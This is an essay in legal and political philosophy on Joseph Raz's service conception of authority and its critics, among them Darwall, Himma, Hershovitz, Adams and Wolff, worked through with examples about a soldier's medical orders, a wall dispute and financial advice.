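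Raz mentions some further advantages of authority. An authority may be less open to temptation or pressure than its subjects, who may know what to do and still fail to do it. Aiming directly at a goal may also be a bad way to reach it. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, classes the whole service conception as an indirect theory, which holds that people should use an imperfect way of making decisions because it gives the best results in the long run. He compares it with Derek Parfit's analysis of how people who want to serve their own interests, or to bring about the best consequences, may do better by not always aiming to do so.

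The word "normal" leaves room for other justifications. Raz says he tried to make his account of how people can come to have authority exhaustive, but has no argument to show that it is.

### The independence condition

Some decisions are worth making oneself even if someone else would choose better. Suppose Ruth's aunts have an excellent record of predicting which marriages in the family will last. Ruth might end up with a more suitable husband if she let them choose, but most people would think it more important that she choose him herself.

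Raz's independence condition limits authority over a person to matters where it is more important for her to conform to reason than to decide for herself. Decisions about the safety of medicines easily meet this condition, because few people would have better lives if they tested their own antibiotics, but decisions about marriage do not. Critics disagree about how much of a person's life the condition protects, but it means that, for Raz, legitimate authority requires more than competence.

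### Counting the same reason twice

Raz claims that a binding directive replaces the opposing reasons that the authority was supposed to consider, and that a person should not weigh the directive alongside them. This claim is called pre-emption.

The dispute over the wall shows what is wrong with counting both the arbitrator's decision and the reasons it already reflects. The arbitrator started from the agreed price of £6,000 and took off £1,500 for the crack. If Tom accepts her figure of £4,500 but then takes off another £1,500 for the crack, he pays £3,000, and the builder loses £3,000 for the crack instead of £1,500. The builder could make the same mistake in the other direction by demanding extra payment for hours of work that the agreed price already covered.

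People can double-count reasons even though reasons usually can't be measured in numbers. The medical officer weighed the danger of malaria against the side effects before she ordered Ruth to take the tablets. If Ruth then weighs the order against the side effects, she counts the side effects twice. If she treats the order and the danger of malaria as two separate reasons to take the tablets, she gives the danger too much weight.

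Ruth could avoid double counting by ignoring the order and weighing the original reasons herself, so the double-counting argument doesn't show that she should count the order and set the other reasons aside. Raz needs the normal justification condition to show that. If Ruth would do better by following the officer than by weighing the reasons herself, and she shouldn't do both, she should follow the officer.

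The argument is also weaker when an authority has overlooked something. If the arbitrator forgot about the crack, her ruling does not reflect it, so Tom would not be counting it twice by considering it now. Raz still thinks the ruling replaces the crack as a reason, because it was her job to consider it. Otherwise Tom could reopen the case whenever he suspected her of missing a point. Other philosophers think people should sometimes weigh a directive together with their own reasons, particularly when they feel sure the authority has made a mistake.

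Under pre-emption, the ruling excludes only Tom's reasons for not paying the builder. He may still pay because he owed the builder for building him a wall.

### Different authority over different people

Under the normal justification condition, whether someone is subject to an authority depends on how well that person would do on a particular matter with and without it, so the answer can vary by person and by matter. Raz calls this a piecemeal approach. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs, and that someone who has lived all his life beside a river may not be subject to the government's authority over the navigation and conservation of that river, though most of their neighbours are.

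The pharmacologist's exemption covers only what she knows better than the regulator. She still has to stop at red lights, because traffic law helps drivers coordinate and her expertise is no substitute for it. Even some drug laws may bind her for the same reason. If hospitals must label dangerous medicines in a standard way, she should follow the rule even though she could have invented a clearer system, because nurses need to recognise the labels.

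An authority's scope can also have gaps within a single field. Suppose that Ruth used to be a physiotherapist, and that 80 of her hundred health decisions concern infections and 20 concern sports injuries.

| | Infections (80 decisions) | Injuries (20 decisions) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth decides everything herself | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| Ruth follows the officer on everything | 78 | 12 | 90 |
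| Ruth follows the officer on infections only | 78 | 18 | 96 |

The officer does better than Ruth overall, but Ruth would do better still if she followed the officer on infections and treated her own sprains. If Ruth knows this and can easily tell a sprain from an infection, the officer has authority over her only on infections. If Ruth could not predict where the officer's mistakes would occur, the officer's authority would extend to both.

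It is not always clear whether a person really does better than an authority in a given kind of case. A driver waiting at a red light in the middle of the night, with no other car in sight, may think she has found such a case. On a straight desert road, she may be right. In a town, she may not have noticed a cyclist without lights, and people who make exceptions for empty junctions may become quicker to judge a junction empty. The relevant comparison is between drivers who always stop and drivers who stop unless the road looks clear to them.

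States do not claim authority in this piecemeal way. Drug laws apply to pharmacologists as they do to everyone else, and a court will not usually acquit someone because she knew more chemistry than the legislators. Raz accepts that political authorities probably have less authority than many of them claim, and perhaps less than any of them claim. He admits that he then has to explain why so many people believe otherwise, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had pointed out to him privately. But he thinks he has less to explain than someone who denies that legitimate authority is possible, because he attributes a smaller mistake to the people who believe these claims.

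A person outside the law's authority may still have good reasons to comply with it. Raz notes that there can be moral reasons to do what the law requires even where the legal authorities are not legitimate, and he mentions the common view that stability is one. The pharmacologist might follow drug laws that don't bind her because she worries that less knowledgeable people would copy her if she broke them.

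### Why a mistaken directive can still bind

If Ruth follows the officer on all one hundred decisions, ten of the orders will be wrong. She would do better to follow only the other ninety, but she does not know which ones they are. If an order bound her only when it was correct, she would have to check every order before obeying it, relying again on her own judgement, which gets only seventy decisions right. Raz says there would be no point in having authorities if their mistaken decisions never bound anyone.

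This fits the dependence thesis, which requires authorities to *try* to reflect their subjects' reasons. If the arbitrator assessed the wall in good faith, her ruling binds Tom even if she put the damage £300 too low, and the builder even if she put it £300 too high.

Raz distinguishes serious mistakes from clear ones with an example from arithmetic. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the error may be tiny, but anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong. Another total may be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the addition. Even if clearly mistaken directives were not binding, people could still benefit from authority, since they can recognise a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work. Raz leaves open whether authorities are limited in this way. He does not think that serious but unclear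 mistakes generally release people from their duty to obey, because people would have to reopen the whole question to find them.

Suppose the officer writes that Ruth should take 250 tablets a day, when the officer plainly meant 250 milligrams. Ruth does not need to study pharmacology to see that the order is a mistake. If the officer instead chose a slightly less effective drug, Ruth could discover this only by comparing the evidence for both drugs, so the order binds her.

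Ruth can also tell that an order is outside the officer's remit, such as one to marry a particular sergeant, without deciding whether it is a good idea.

### The reasons a directive leaves in place

A directive excludes only the reasons the authority was supposed to consider. Suppose the officer has ordered Ruth to report to the clinic at eight o'clock for her tablets, and on the way she finds a man bleeding by the road. The order excludes her wish to stay in bed and her view that nine would be more convenient. It does not exclude the man's need for help, which the officer had no opportunity to consider. Ruth has to weigh that need against the order, and she should obviously stop.

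Raz's theory therefore does not imply that a binding directive always settles what a person should do. It also leaves Ruth free to act on evidence that the officer is drunk or has taken money from a drug company, because such evidence bears on whether the officer's orders should replace her own judgement at all. An order also does not exclude every moral objection. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz discusses a soldier who thinks he should obey an order to seize a civilian's van, whatever he thinks of the order's merits, but who might have refused an order to commit an atrocity.

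To apply the theory, people must be able to tell which reasons an authority was supposed to consider. Sometimes this is easy, as when army regulations state that medical officers decide on treatment and commanders decide on duties. It is harder for a driver with a seriously ill passenger who wonders whether a speed limit applies to her. She should use her own judgement if the legislators left emergencies to drivers, but not if they were supposed to consider emergencies when they set the limit, and the law may not make clear which is the case.

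### When two authorities disagree

Because authority is piecemeal on this theory, Ruth may be subject to several authorities at once who may give her conflicting directives. Suppose the medical officer orders her to stay in bed on Tuesday and her commander orders her to stand guard that night. What she should do depends on how their responsibilities are related.

If the commander was responsible for considering medical orders when he drew up the list of guards, his order replaces both the medical officer's order and Ruth's other reasons for staying in bed, so she should stand guard. If the regulations instead give the medical officer the last word on who is fit for duty, Ruth should stay in bed, because the commander has no authority to put a sick soldier on guard.

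If two medical officers of equal rank prescribe different drugs, neither order settles which officer Ruth should follow. Raz's normal justification condition still applies, so she should follow whichever officer would bring her closer to what her reasons support, usually the one who makes fewer mistakes. Reliability matters less when the benefit comes from coordination. If rival governments issue traffic rules for the same city, a driver should normally follow the rules other drivers are following.

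Sometimes two authorities each consider only their own side of a question. The medical officer may have thought only about Ruth's fever, and the commander only about the danger of an attack. Neither order then excludes the reasons behind the other. Ruth has two conflicting duties and has to judge for herself which matters more on this occasion, unless she can find someone with the authority to decide between them.

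### Being able to know who has authority

Suppose a clerk in Ruth's unit has an extraordinary gift for choosing the right drug, but he has kept no records and nobody can discover his gift. Ruth would make fewer mistakes if she tried to follow his instructions, so the normal justification condition holds, and being right about the drug matters more than deciding for herself. It would still be strange to say that she has a duty to obey him.

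Raz excludes such cases with the knowability condition. Someone has authority only if the subjects could learn through reasonable inquiry that the other conditions are met. Raz argues that the purpose of authority is to help people conform better to reason. They can get this help reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what that person has directed them to do. If Ruth followed the gifted clerk, she would be lucky, because she would have had just as much reason to follow any of the other clerks, most of whom know nothing about malaria.

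The condition can be met even if people never make the inquiry. A soldier who never checks whether the medical officer is competent may still have a duty to obey her, provided he could have found out. How much inquiry is reasonable depends partly on what is at stake. A month is too long to spend checking whether a museum attendant is entitled to tell visitors where to leave their umbrellas, but it may not be too long to spend on inquiries before agreeing to years of dangerous treatment.

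Placani (2021) doubts that people can satisfy the knowability condition in practice. Ruth is relatively well placed to do so, because she could look into the medical officer's record. A citizen who wants to know whether following her government's drug laws would help her conform better to reason has no such record for her own case, and she may have to rely on experts the government appointed.

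## The objection that superior competence gives no right to command

Suppose the malaria specialist Ruth met on the train is better than the medical officer at choosing drugs and spotting side effects. The specialist shows Ruth her record, and Ruth can see that she would stay healthier by following the specialist's instructions. Several philosophers think the specialist would still have no right to command Ruth. They agree with Raz, against Wolff, that people can have practical authority, but deny that anyone gets it just by being good at directing others.

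In 2006 Raz addressed this criticism, the most common one from people who wanted to amend his theory rather than reject it. They thought rulers needed some special connection with the people they ruled, and that the service conception left it out. Raz granted that his account relied on very few ideas and might look "too thin". His critics disagree among themselves about what he should add.

### The wrong kind of reason

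In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Stephen Darwall (2011) argues that Raz's normal justification condition provides "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If an uncle offered Ruth £1,000 to believe that malaria comes from bad air, she would have a reason to try to believe it, but the money would not be evidence that it does. Similarly, Darwall thinks the benefits of treating someone as an authority may be reasons to do so, but they don't show that the person is one.

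Darwall thinks authority involves accountability. If the medical officer has authority over Ruth and Ruth throws her tablets away, the officer may demand an explanation and Ruth owes her one. He calls such relations second-personal, because they hold between someone who makes a demand and the person she addresses. He agrees with Raz that a binding directive excludes some of the subject's other reasons, but he thinks it does so because the subject is accountable to someone for complying.

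Darwall's main counterexample, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, concerns saving for retirement. Darwall supposes that he has reasons of self-interest to save, apart from any duty to support himself or his family. He would act on these reasons better if he followed a financial expert's directives, and the value of making his own choices does not outweigh this benefit. He adds the condition that he would do better by treating the expert as entitled to give him orders than by treating her as an adviser.

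Suppose Tom saves £200 a month and an expert tells him to leave the money in a dull fund for thirty years. If Tom treated this as advice, he would panic and sell whenever the market fell, but if he treated it as an order, he would leave the money alone and retire with twice as much. Raz's condition therefore seems to hold. But if Tom takes the money out in the tenth year and buys a boat, he has only been foolish. The expert may be exasperated, but Tom doesn't owe her an apology, and she has no right to make him sell the boat.

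McBride points out that the example does not depend on Darwall's own theory of authority. Raz himself says that people who exercise authority appeal to a duty to obey. If his condition can hold where nobody has such a duty, it does not explain where authority comes from.

### Raz's reply

Raz agreed in 2010 that the financial expert had no practical authority, but he denied that she met his condition. In his view, she has theoretical authority. Once she tells Tom which fund is best, and he believes her because she is an expert, he knows as much as she does about what he should do, so he has nothing to gain by treating her words as an order.

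Raz concluded that his condition is not met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view. He made an exception for views that depend on the fact that the expert will give the instruction. This covers traffic law, where a legislature's view that drivers should keep left can be correct because the legislature is about to tell them to. Raz also exempted directives that make a vague limit definite, such as a regulator's decision on how much of an impurity is too much in a tablet.

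McBride finds two principles behind this reply. First, Raz's condition does not hold on a particular matter if, once instructed, the subject knows as much about it as the person giving the instruction. Second, the subject must be able to know that the other person knows better. If Tom couldn't tell that the woman was an expert, he would learn nothing from her instruction. Together, the principles mean that she can never acquire authority over him by expertise alone. He has to be able to recognise her superior knowledge, but if he does, he knows as much as she does about each matter once she has instructed him on it.

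McBride does not say whether the reply succeeds, but he notes that Raz has changed the example slightly. Raz's expert says only which fund Tom should choose *if* he is going to invest. To tell him that he should invest, she would need to know much more about his life, such as whether he will soon need the money for something else.

McBride also does not explain why the first principle does not apply to traffic law. This needs explaining, because drivers know as much as the legislature about which side to use once it has published the law. Raz's own wording accounts for it better than McBride's principle does. The legislature made left the correct side, rather than passing on a fact that drivers could have looked up.

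The reply does not deal with Tom's panic, however. He may know everything the expert knows about the fund and still sell at the wrong moment. Raz counted help in resisting temptation among the advantages of authority, and Tom would still benefit from that help after learning all the facts. The reply therefore does not seem to defeat Darwall's example, at least in this version.

The reply also threatens some authority that Raz wanted to defend. When the medical officer orders Ruth to take a certain drug, Ruth can infer that it is the best one for her. If this is enough to end the officer's authority over the choice of drug, the officer keeps authority mainly over matters such as which day the unit attends the clinic. Likewise, the regulator becomes only an adviser to a customer who wants to know whether a medicine is safe. Raz could avoid this result by asking, before the officer has issued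 any orders, whether Ruth would do better to follow the officer for the whole year, but Tom's financial expert would also pass that test.

### Good reasons to follow someone, and her right to be obeyed

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, distinguishes being justified in accepting someone's directives from that person having a right to rule. He may have excellent reasons to follow his doctor's directive to eat more vegetables, but it doesn't follow that she has a right to rule him, even on diet, or that he wrongs her by eating chips.

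Himma tests the distinction with a director who never makes a mistake about morality and always orders what it requires. If she orders Ruth to repay a debt, Ruth must repay it, but she already had to because she owed the money. Himma concludes that even perfect judgement does not give the director the power to create duties by giving orders. He argues similarly that someone who drives on the wrong side of the road does wrong by endangering people who rely on the traffic rule, and that disobeying the legislature is not a further wrong.

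A perfect director is an awkward test of Raz's theory because she never issues a mistaken directive, and Raz thinks some mistaken directives can bind. The medical officer, who can make mistakes, is a better test. Raz thinks Ruth has a duty to take the drug the officer orders even if the officer has made a mistake that Ruth couldn't easily spot. Himma's argument implies that she has no duty to take it, though she may have been sensible to follow the order.

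Himma is especially interested in punishment. If another family's teenage daughter steals from James, she has wronged him, but her parents may punish her and he may not. Himma thinks this is because she owes obedience to them in particular, and he suggests that a state may punish people for disobedience only if they owe obedience to it. On this view, a state's superior knowledge doesn't entitle it to punish, since knowing less than someone doesn't create a duty to obey them.

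Himma imagines two countries. In Coercia, officials enact exactly the laws that reason requires, but they regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. The subjects hate the officials and would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, the officials are no wiser than anyone else, but the citizens elect them, can remove them, and have a chance to be heard before important decisions. Raz's condition appears to make Coercia legitimate, because its people would make fewer mistakes by following its laws than by relying on their own judgement. It does not support Consentia's legitimacy. Himma thinks any plausible theory should reach nearly the opposite result.

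Himma also objects that a state could pass Raz's test and still control its citizens' sex lives or execute people for parking beside fire hydrants. He says he knows of no passage in which Raz decides whether authority extends to everything reason requires. But Raz's independence condition limits how far authority extends, and it plausibly protects people's choice of whom to kiss. Raz could also say that a right to be obeyed does not include a right to use every means of enforcing obedience.

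The case of Coercia is harder for him. He might argue that when officials despise the people they govern, it is more important for those people to decide for themselves, even if they make more mistakes. This would give the right answer, but the independence condition would then have to cover how officials treat their subjects as well as which decisions people should make for themselves, and that would concede much of what his critics want.

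### Fair procedures and roles

In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz (2003) argues that how a government reaches its decisions matters in its own right. He says he does not care whether his guitar teacher learned her methods from academic theory or years of experience, so long as he improves. But people do care how governments make decisions, and they object to decisions made behind closed doors even when the decisions are good. Raz's condition concerns only whether people do well by following the directives.

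Hershovitz thinks that Raz's initial question, what could give some people a right to rule others, overlooks the democratic ideal of citizens binding themselves by deciding together. When a football team decides which tournament to enter, or a married couple decides where to live, the decision can bind the people who took part. He sees no reason why a political community should be different. He adds that moral experts are harder to identify than medical ones, so citizens show one another respect by making shared moral decisions as equals.

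However, a player who dislikes the tournament can leave the team, while Wolff's outvoted conscript cannot easily leave the country. Hershovitz calls this the problem of losers and does not claim to solve it. Wolff would say that the conscript has not bound himself. Hershovitz could answer that the conscript had the same say as everyone else and that nobody was entitled to more. This explains why the procedure was fair to him, but not why he should act against his own judgement.

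In 2003 Hershovitz aimed his objection at political authority, and in *The Role of Authority* (2010) he extended it to authority in general. He argued that being able to perform the function of an authority does not make someone an authority, and that philosophers should look instead at the roles people hold, such as chef, teacher and parent. A head chef, for example, can order a cook to start a sauce again, but a better chef who is eating in the restaurant cannot, even if the sauce would improve. Hershovitz thinks that justifying the head chef's authority requires justifying the practice in which head chefs have it.

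This explains why a mediocre medical officer may have authority that the specialist on the train lacks. But bad practices have roles too, and an overseer on a slave plantation had a well-defined role but no right to anyone's obedience. Whether a role carries authority therefore depends almost entirely on what justifies the practice, and Raz could say that a practice is justified when it helps the people in it to conform to reason. Competence would then matter in choosing how to run kitchens and armies, even if it gave no individual a right to command.

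Another possibility is that it is sometimes valuable for a particular person to control what someone else does. A host may tell her guests to take off their shoes even if she knows no more about carpets than they do. Her authority is justified because it is good for people to have a say over what happens in their own homes. There is no similar value in the specialist controlling which tablets Ruth takes. Ruth's health depends on taking the right ones, whether she learns which they are from the specialist, a friend or a leaflet. If authority needs this kind of justification, a person does not gain it just by being right, because being right is no reason for the decision to be theirs.

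*Public Conception of Political Authority* contends that even laws that are just, consented to and made by a fair procedure can be tyrannical. It gives the example of the Israelites at Sinai who, on the traditional interpretation, promised to follow God's rules before they knew what the rules were.

### Conditions on the person who commands

Strangers sometimes tell smokers in the street to stop smoking. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, reports a typical response, "Just who do you think you are?" The smoker may know that the stranger is right about her health, but she objects to being treated as an inferior in a decision about her own life. Adams thinks Raz overlooks this objection because he mainly asks when it is reasonable for someone to defer. It can be reasonable to let an interior designer redecorate your house, but she still needs your permission to come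 in.

Commanding someone also makes her vulnerable, because she acts on the commander's judgement and may suffer if it is bad. Adams concludes that one person has authority over another only under four conditions:

- **Duty:** The subject already has a duty important enough to defeat her right to decide for herself.
- **Precedence:** She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the other person's commands than by following her own judgement.
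- **Acceptance:** The person in command understands that she has authority and accepts responsibility for using it.
- **Trustworthiness:** She is competent and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that matches how vulnerable the subject becomes.

The precedence condition is essentially Raz's normal justification condition restricted to duties. This restriction excludes Tom's financial expert, since Tom has no duty to retire rich, as well as most cooking instructors and personal trainers. Adams mentions that critics have also worried about "reliable computers", which on Raz's theory might acquire authority over us simply by giving good answers. Whether a computer could accept responsibility is a separate question.

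Adams gives an example in which all four conditions hold. You are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, and you find some badly injured hikers. You have a duty to help them, she knows how, and she is willing to take charge. Adams thinks you must do what she says, even if you disagree. If your friend knew no more medicine than you, she would have no authority. She would also have none if she were a doctor mainly interested in studying hiking injuries. You might still learn something from her instructions, but you should check them against your own judgement.

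This brings Adams much closer to Raz than Darwall or Himma is. Nobody appointed or elected the doctor, and you did not agree to obey her. Her authority comes largely from her competence and the injured hikers' need for your help. Himma requires a duty that people owe to the authority, whereas Adams denies that you owe your deference to the doctor. Owens shows that the general idea of authority leaves this open. On his definition, disobeying a valid command breaches an obligation but may or may not wrong the person who gave it.

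The acceptance condition is less obviously right. One worry is that it seems to describe how a good commander behaves rather than who has a right to command. Another is that it would oddly let an officer release her soldiers from their duties just by disregarding her own. Adams replies to the first worry with the example of parents, who can lose their powers over a child if they abuse her. The second is less serious for armies and governments, because Adams applies the conditions to the whole institution. An individual official can have authority without being personally trustworthy, as long as the system that delegated it to her is trustworthy.

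Adams thinks a government has no authority over its citizens if it does not recognise its responsibilities to them. Its citizens may still have to follow its rules on storing industrial chemicals, because the rules are a good guide to doing so safely. Raz's critics can say the same of many laws. They deny that competence creates a right to command, not that people should often do what competent officials say.

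### Consent and membership

The subject's own consent might supply the missing connection. Raz considered this later in his 2006 article and answered that consent binds only where something like his own conditions hold. A promise to be a slave, for example, does not bind the person who makes it. Consent therefore can't create authority by itself, and we need to know what makes some agreements worth respecting. Himma quotes Raz's earlier complaint that consent theories assume consent creates obligations but "[do] not explain why".

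Some of Raz's critics agree with him here. Hershovitz compares consenting to a wicked government with promising to commit an atrocity. Himma raises different doubts, using the example of a man who promises to meet a woman at the library. She says she doesn't believe him and walks off, then changes her mind and goes to look for him. Himma thinks the man has broken no obligation by staying at home, because she never accepted his promise. He also thinks that if a state's authority rested entirely on a citizen's consent, the citizen could end it at any time by withdrawing that consent.

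The example of slavery shows that some agreements do not bind, but not that an agreement to obey binds only if obeying helps the person act on her reasons better than she otherwise would. Suppose James takes a job in a bookshop and agrees that the manager will decide where the books go. James has the better eye for a display, and the shop would do just as well if he arranged his own corner. Most people would still think he should put the books where the manager tells him to. Raz could say that James has a reason to keep his agreement, and that he conforms to it best by following the manager's instructions. But then James's duty to obey would come mainly from the agreement, as consent theorists have always said.

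Adams thinks Raz understates the role of consent because Raz focuses on whether deferring is sensible. Consent seems to add little to that question, since people should agree to defer only when they already have good reason to. But if the question is who has the right to decide, consent can matter a great deal, because it can create a duty. Adams therefore thinks consent can be the basis of an employer's authority. That authority still has limits, because an employer who orders a murder or a suicide fails the acceptance and trustworthiness conditions, whatever the employee agreed to.

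Raz gives a similar answer about membership of a community. In a passage that Himma quotes, he accepts that identifying with a group often gives people proper grounds for accepting an authority. Ruth may follow her officers partly out of loyalty to her regiment. But Raz thinks such loyalty expresses trust that the officers will do their job properly, so there must be a standard for doing it properly. If they were hopeless at it, Ruth's loyalty would be misplaced and would not give them authority. His critics can accept this and still say that the standard includes treating soldiers fairly and taking responsibility for them, as well as making good decisions.

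### A stranger who gives orders

Suppose the specialist on the train writes out a timetable and orders Ruth to take a tablet every Monday for a year. Ruth has checked the specialist's record and knows she would do well to follow the timetable. Most people would call it good advice, no matter how forcefully the specialist put it.

Raz can agree by repeating what he said about the financial expert, but he must then accept that the medical officer is also only an adviser on many medical questions. To keep the officer's authority over those questions, he must either explain why the specialist has none or accept that Ruth has a duty to obey a stranger whom nobody appointed. That duty may be less alarming than it sounds, because it would cover only matters on which Ruth does worse alone and would not entitle the specialist to punish her. It would still be surprising that Ruth could acquire it by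 talking to someone on a train.

Darwall and Himma can easily say that Ruth does not owe the specialist obedience, but they must also accept that Ruth may ignore someone she knows is right, and harm herself, without breaching any duty to that person. This seems correct while only Ruth's health is at stake. It is more controversial if the train crashes and the specialist, the only doctor on board, tells Ruth how to move an injured man. Adams would say that the specialist has real authority until help arrives. Himma's argument implies that Ruth has a duty to the injured man to move him safely, but no duty to the specialist.

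Those who base authority on roles or fair procedures must also accept that the right to command will sometimes belong to the less competent person. The army's medical officer, rather than the specialist, may have that right even if Ruth would be healthier following the specialist's advice. Raz's theory can allow this where the officer's position lets her coordinate the unit, but not where the only relevant difference is that she is worse at choosing Ruth's drugs.

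Wolff would agree that the specialist has no right to Ruth's obedience, but he would not see how an appointment, an election or a willingness to take responsibility could give the officer one, because in each case Ruth lets someone else make the final decision. Darwall, Himma and Hershovitz offer reasons why she might owe obedience to one person rather than another, but these do not by themselves explain how she can obey and still take responsibility for what she does. Raz tries to explain this by arguing that obedience can be a way of acting on her own reasons. His critics can borrow that argument, as Adams partly does, or deny that a responsible person must always make the final decision herself.

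## Whether choosing whom to obey is enough for self-government

In January, Ruth checks the medical officer's record and decides to follow the officer's orders about her health for the rest of the year. In June, the officer orders her to switch malaria drugs. Ruth would rather stay on the old one, but she switches. Raz thinks she is still relying on herself, because her own judgement led her to follow the officer. Wolff would say that she used her judgement in January and has not used it since.

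### Raz's reply

Raz's 1979 reply to Wolff, in the opening chapter of *The Authority of Law*, starts from the principle that "reason never justifies abandoning one's autonomy" (quoted in Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*). Autonomy here means acting on one's own judgement of what one ought to do, all things considered. Raz called the principle one of rationality rather than morality. Someone who acts against her own view of what her reasons support overall is irrational, whether or not she wrongs anybody.

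Ruth has to take her own reliability into account. In June she still thinks the old drug is better, but she also thinks she ought to take the new one, because she has found that the officer's choices turn out better than hers. If she stayed on the old drug, she would be going against her own judgement of what she ought to do, all things considered. On Raz's principle, disobedience rather than obedience would compromise her autonomy.

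In 2006, Raz added that people value being able to judge for themselves and act on the result, but that the purpose of this ability is to secure conformity with reason. He allowed that an ability may have some value beyond its usefulness, but thought even that value depended on people using it successfully. On this view, a hiker who follows a compass through fog instead of her own sense of direction still serves the purpose of that sense, which is to help her get down the mountain.

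Raz said that a person who follows an authority keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she uses her own judgement in deciding to recognise it, just as she does in deciding to keep her promises, take advice or use technical devices. For example, someone who sets an alarm clock for seven and gets up when it rings is relying on the judgement she made the night before, even if she would now much rather stay in bed.

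Pre-emption also leaves Ruth free to keep thinking the old drug was better, and to say so. She can write to the officer's superiors and campaign for different regulations. Wolff said that people stop deliberating about what they do when they submit to another person's will. Ruth still deliberates, but her deliberation no longer affects which drug she takes, and Wolff could reasonably object to that.

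### Who decided that Ruth should change drugs

Owens quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another", which Raz considered its most basic feature. If so, Ruth did not make the decision in June. She had decided to take whatever the officer chose, and the officer chose the new drug. *A Sheep in Wolff's Clothing* (Turner 2014) quotes Wolff's line that an autonomous man "is not subject to the will of another". Ruth has been subject to the officer's will for five months. She agreed to this beforehand, so the arrangement is her own doing, but it is harder to see how her agreement makes each thing she does under it her own.

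Raz's comparisons do not fully address this point. The alarm clock rings at seven because Ruth chose seven. When she promises to meet a friend for dinner, she knows what she is promising. When she gets advice, she can still reject it. In each case she has already decided what to do or can still decide. A closer comparison would be a navigation device that picks the route while the driver picks the destination. Most people would say that a woman who follows its instructions to her sister's house has driven herself there, even though she didn't know in advance which roads she would take.

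How far this helps Raz depends on what the officer is deciding. If Ruth only wants to avoid malaria and the officer works out how, the officer resembles the navigation device. But if the new drug protects Ruth better and gives her bad dreams, the officer has also decided how much sleep is worth losing for a lower risk of fever. That is partly a decision about what Ruth should aim for. A government makes many more decisions of this kind, for example when it sets taxes or declares war.

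*The Structure of the Conflict between Authority and Autonomy* (2014) separates two ideas that Wolff combines in his argument. The first is that a morally autonomous person must be the author of the norms she obeys. The second is that she must judge for herself which reasons should guide her, and act accordingly. Raz's reply addresses the second idea. Ruth did judge for herself that she should follow the officer.

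Raz also answers the first idea by arguing that people don't create their basic reasons anyway. He held that "reasons precede the will", and that someone's will can create new reasons only where there is already a reason to let it do so. The danger of malaria gives Ruth a reason to protect herself whether she likes it or not. If she never wrote the rules she lives by, she doesn't lose authorship of them when an officer applies them for her. Wolff cannot accept this, because he thought obligations between people come from their agreements. So this part of the dispute is about where obligations come from, and neither man can win it just by analysing the concept of authority.

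Raz could also deny that Ruth decided once and then merely followed. She should notice if the officer is drunk, if an order falls outside the officer's remit, or if soldiers on the new drug keep collapsing, so she has to keep reviewing her decision to follow the officer. This makes her more like an employer who supervises a bookkeeper than someone who has signed herself into servitude. That is a good reply to the charge that she has abandoned her responsibilities, but supervising the officer's decisions still involves less self-government than making them herself.

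Gur concludes that even if the service conception meets Wolff's challenge, it does not remove all the tension between authority and autonomy. The conception relies on a "balancing act" in which one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Ruth keeps control over whom she follows and gives up control over which drug she takes. This seems to describe her position better than either Raz or Wolff does. It is awkward for Raz, who wrote as though she lost nothing she had a duty to keep. But it does not restore Wolff's conclusion, because losing some autonomy rules out authority only if no gain could justify the loss.

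Gur also points out that the puzzle has practical dangers, quoting the psychologist Stanley Milgram on people's tendency to lose their sense of responsibility when they submit to authority. If that tendency is strong, many people will stop the supervision that Raz's defence relies on. Authority and autonomy could still be compatible, but they would go together less often in practice than in Raz's examples.

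Other critics think the losses are more fundamental. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) claims that authority as Raz conceives it is incompatible with any plausible view of autonomy or of rationality. For Coyne (2021), in *Liberal Theories of Political Authority*, the problem is that a legitimate state may demand that citizens not act on some considerations they find morally important. If respect for autonomy means that citizens ought to act on their moral reasons as they understand them, being free to think about those reasons isn't enough.

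Turner draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He accepts that Raz's kind of authority is compatible with autonomy, but thinks this is because it isn't practical authority at all and gives nobody a right to rule. This view has some merit, because the more Ruth's own assessment explains why she takes the drug, the less the officer's right to command her seems to matter. Turner proposes adding a promise to obey, but that would not answer Wolff's complaint, since Wolff thought people could give up their autonomy by making a promise.

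### People who do not accept the authority

Raz says Ruth remains self-reliant because her own judgement leads her to recognise the officer's authority. Ben, who serves in the same unit, believes army doctors are in the pay of drug companies. He is wrong, and would do better to follow the officer's orders. If he has a duty to obey, it goes against his judgement about both the drug and the officer.

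Kirby asks whether, on Raz's theory, an authority can bind someone who doesn't believe it meets the conditions of legitimacy. He finds passages that support each answer. In one, Raz defends the knowability condition by arguing that people cannot reliably conform to directives without reliable beliefs about who has authority. Kirby notes that this isn't strictly true, because a person may conform very reliably out of fear of punishment or because someone has manipulated him. He therefore takes Raz to mean that authority should help people who are themselves *trying* to do what their reasons support. An authority cannot give that help to someone who doesn't believe it is legitimate.

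Elsewhere Raz says governments have authority over people who reject them. He mentions Nazis and religious extremists as people "we need a government to control", and he says laws bind citizens whether or not they agree with them. This matters particularly to Raz because he was a perfectionist, meaning he thought a government may act on true beliefs about what makes a life good, even when many citizens dispute them. If a government's authority depended on citizens believing in it, the government would lose authority over those who disagreed.

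Kirby considers several solutions. The first requires only that people would come to believe in the authority if they looked into it properly, even if they don't believe in it now. Kirby objects that people on all sides have long investigated abortion, animal rights and religion, and they disagree as much as ever. If inquiry did bring everyone to agree, a government could appeal to reasons that all its citizens shared and would not need Raz's theory.

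That answer is a little hasty, because citizens who disagree about religion may still agree that a regulator is better than they are at testing medicines. Inquiry could then establish the regulator's authority without settling what makes a life good. Kirby's objection is much stronger against a government that wants to promote a contested ideal, which is the kind of government Raz wanted to defend.

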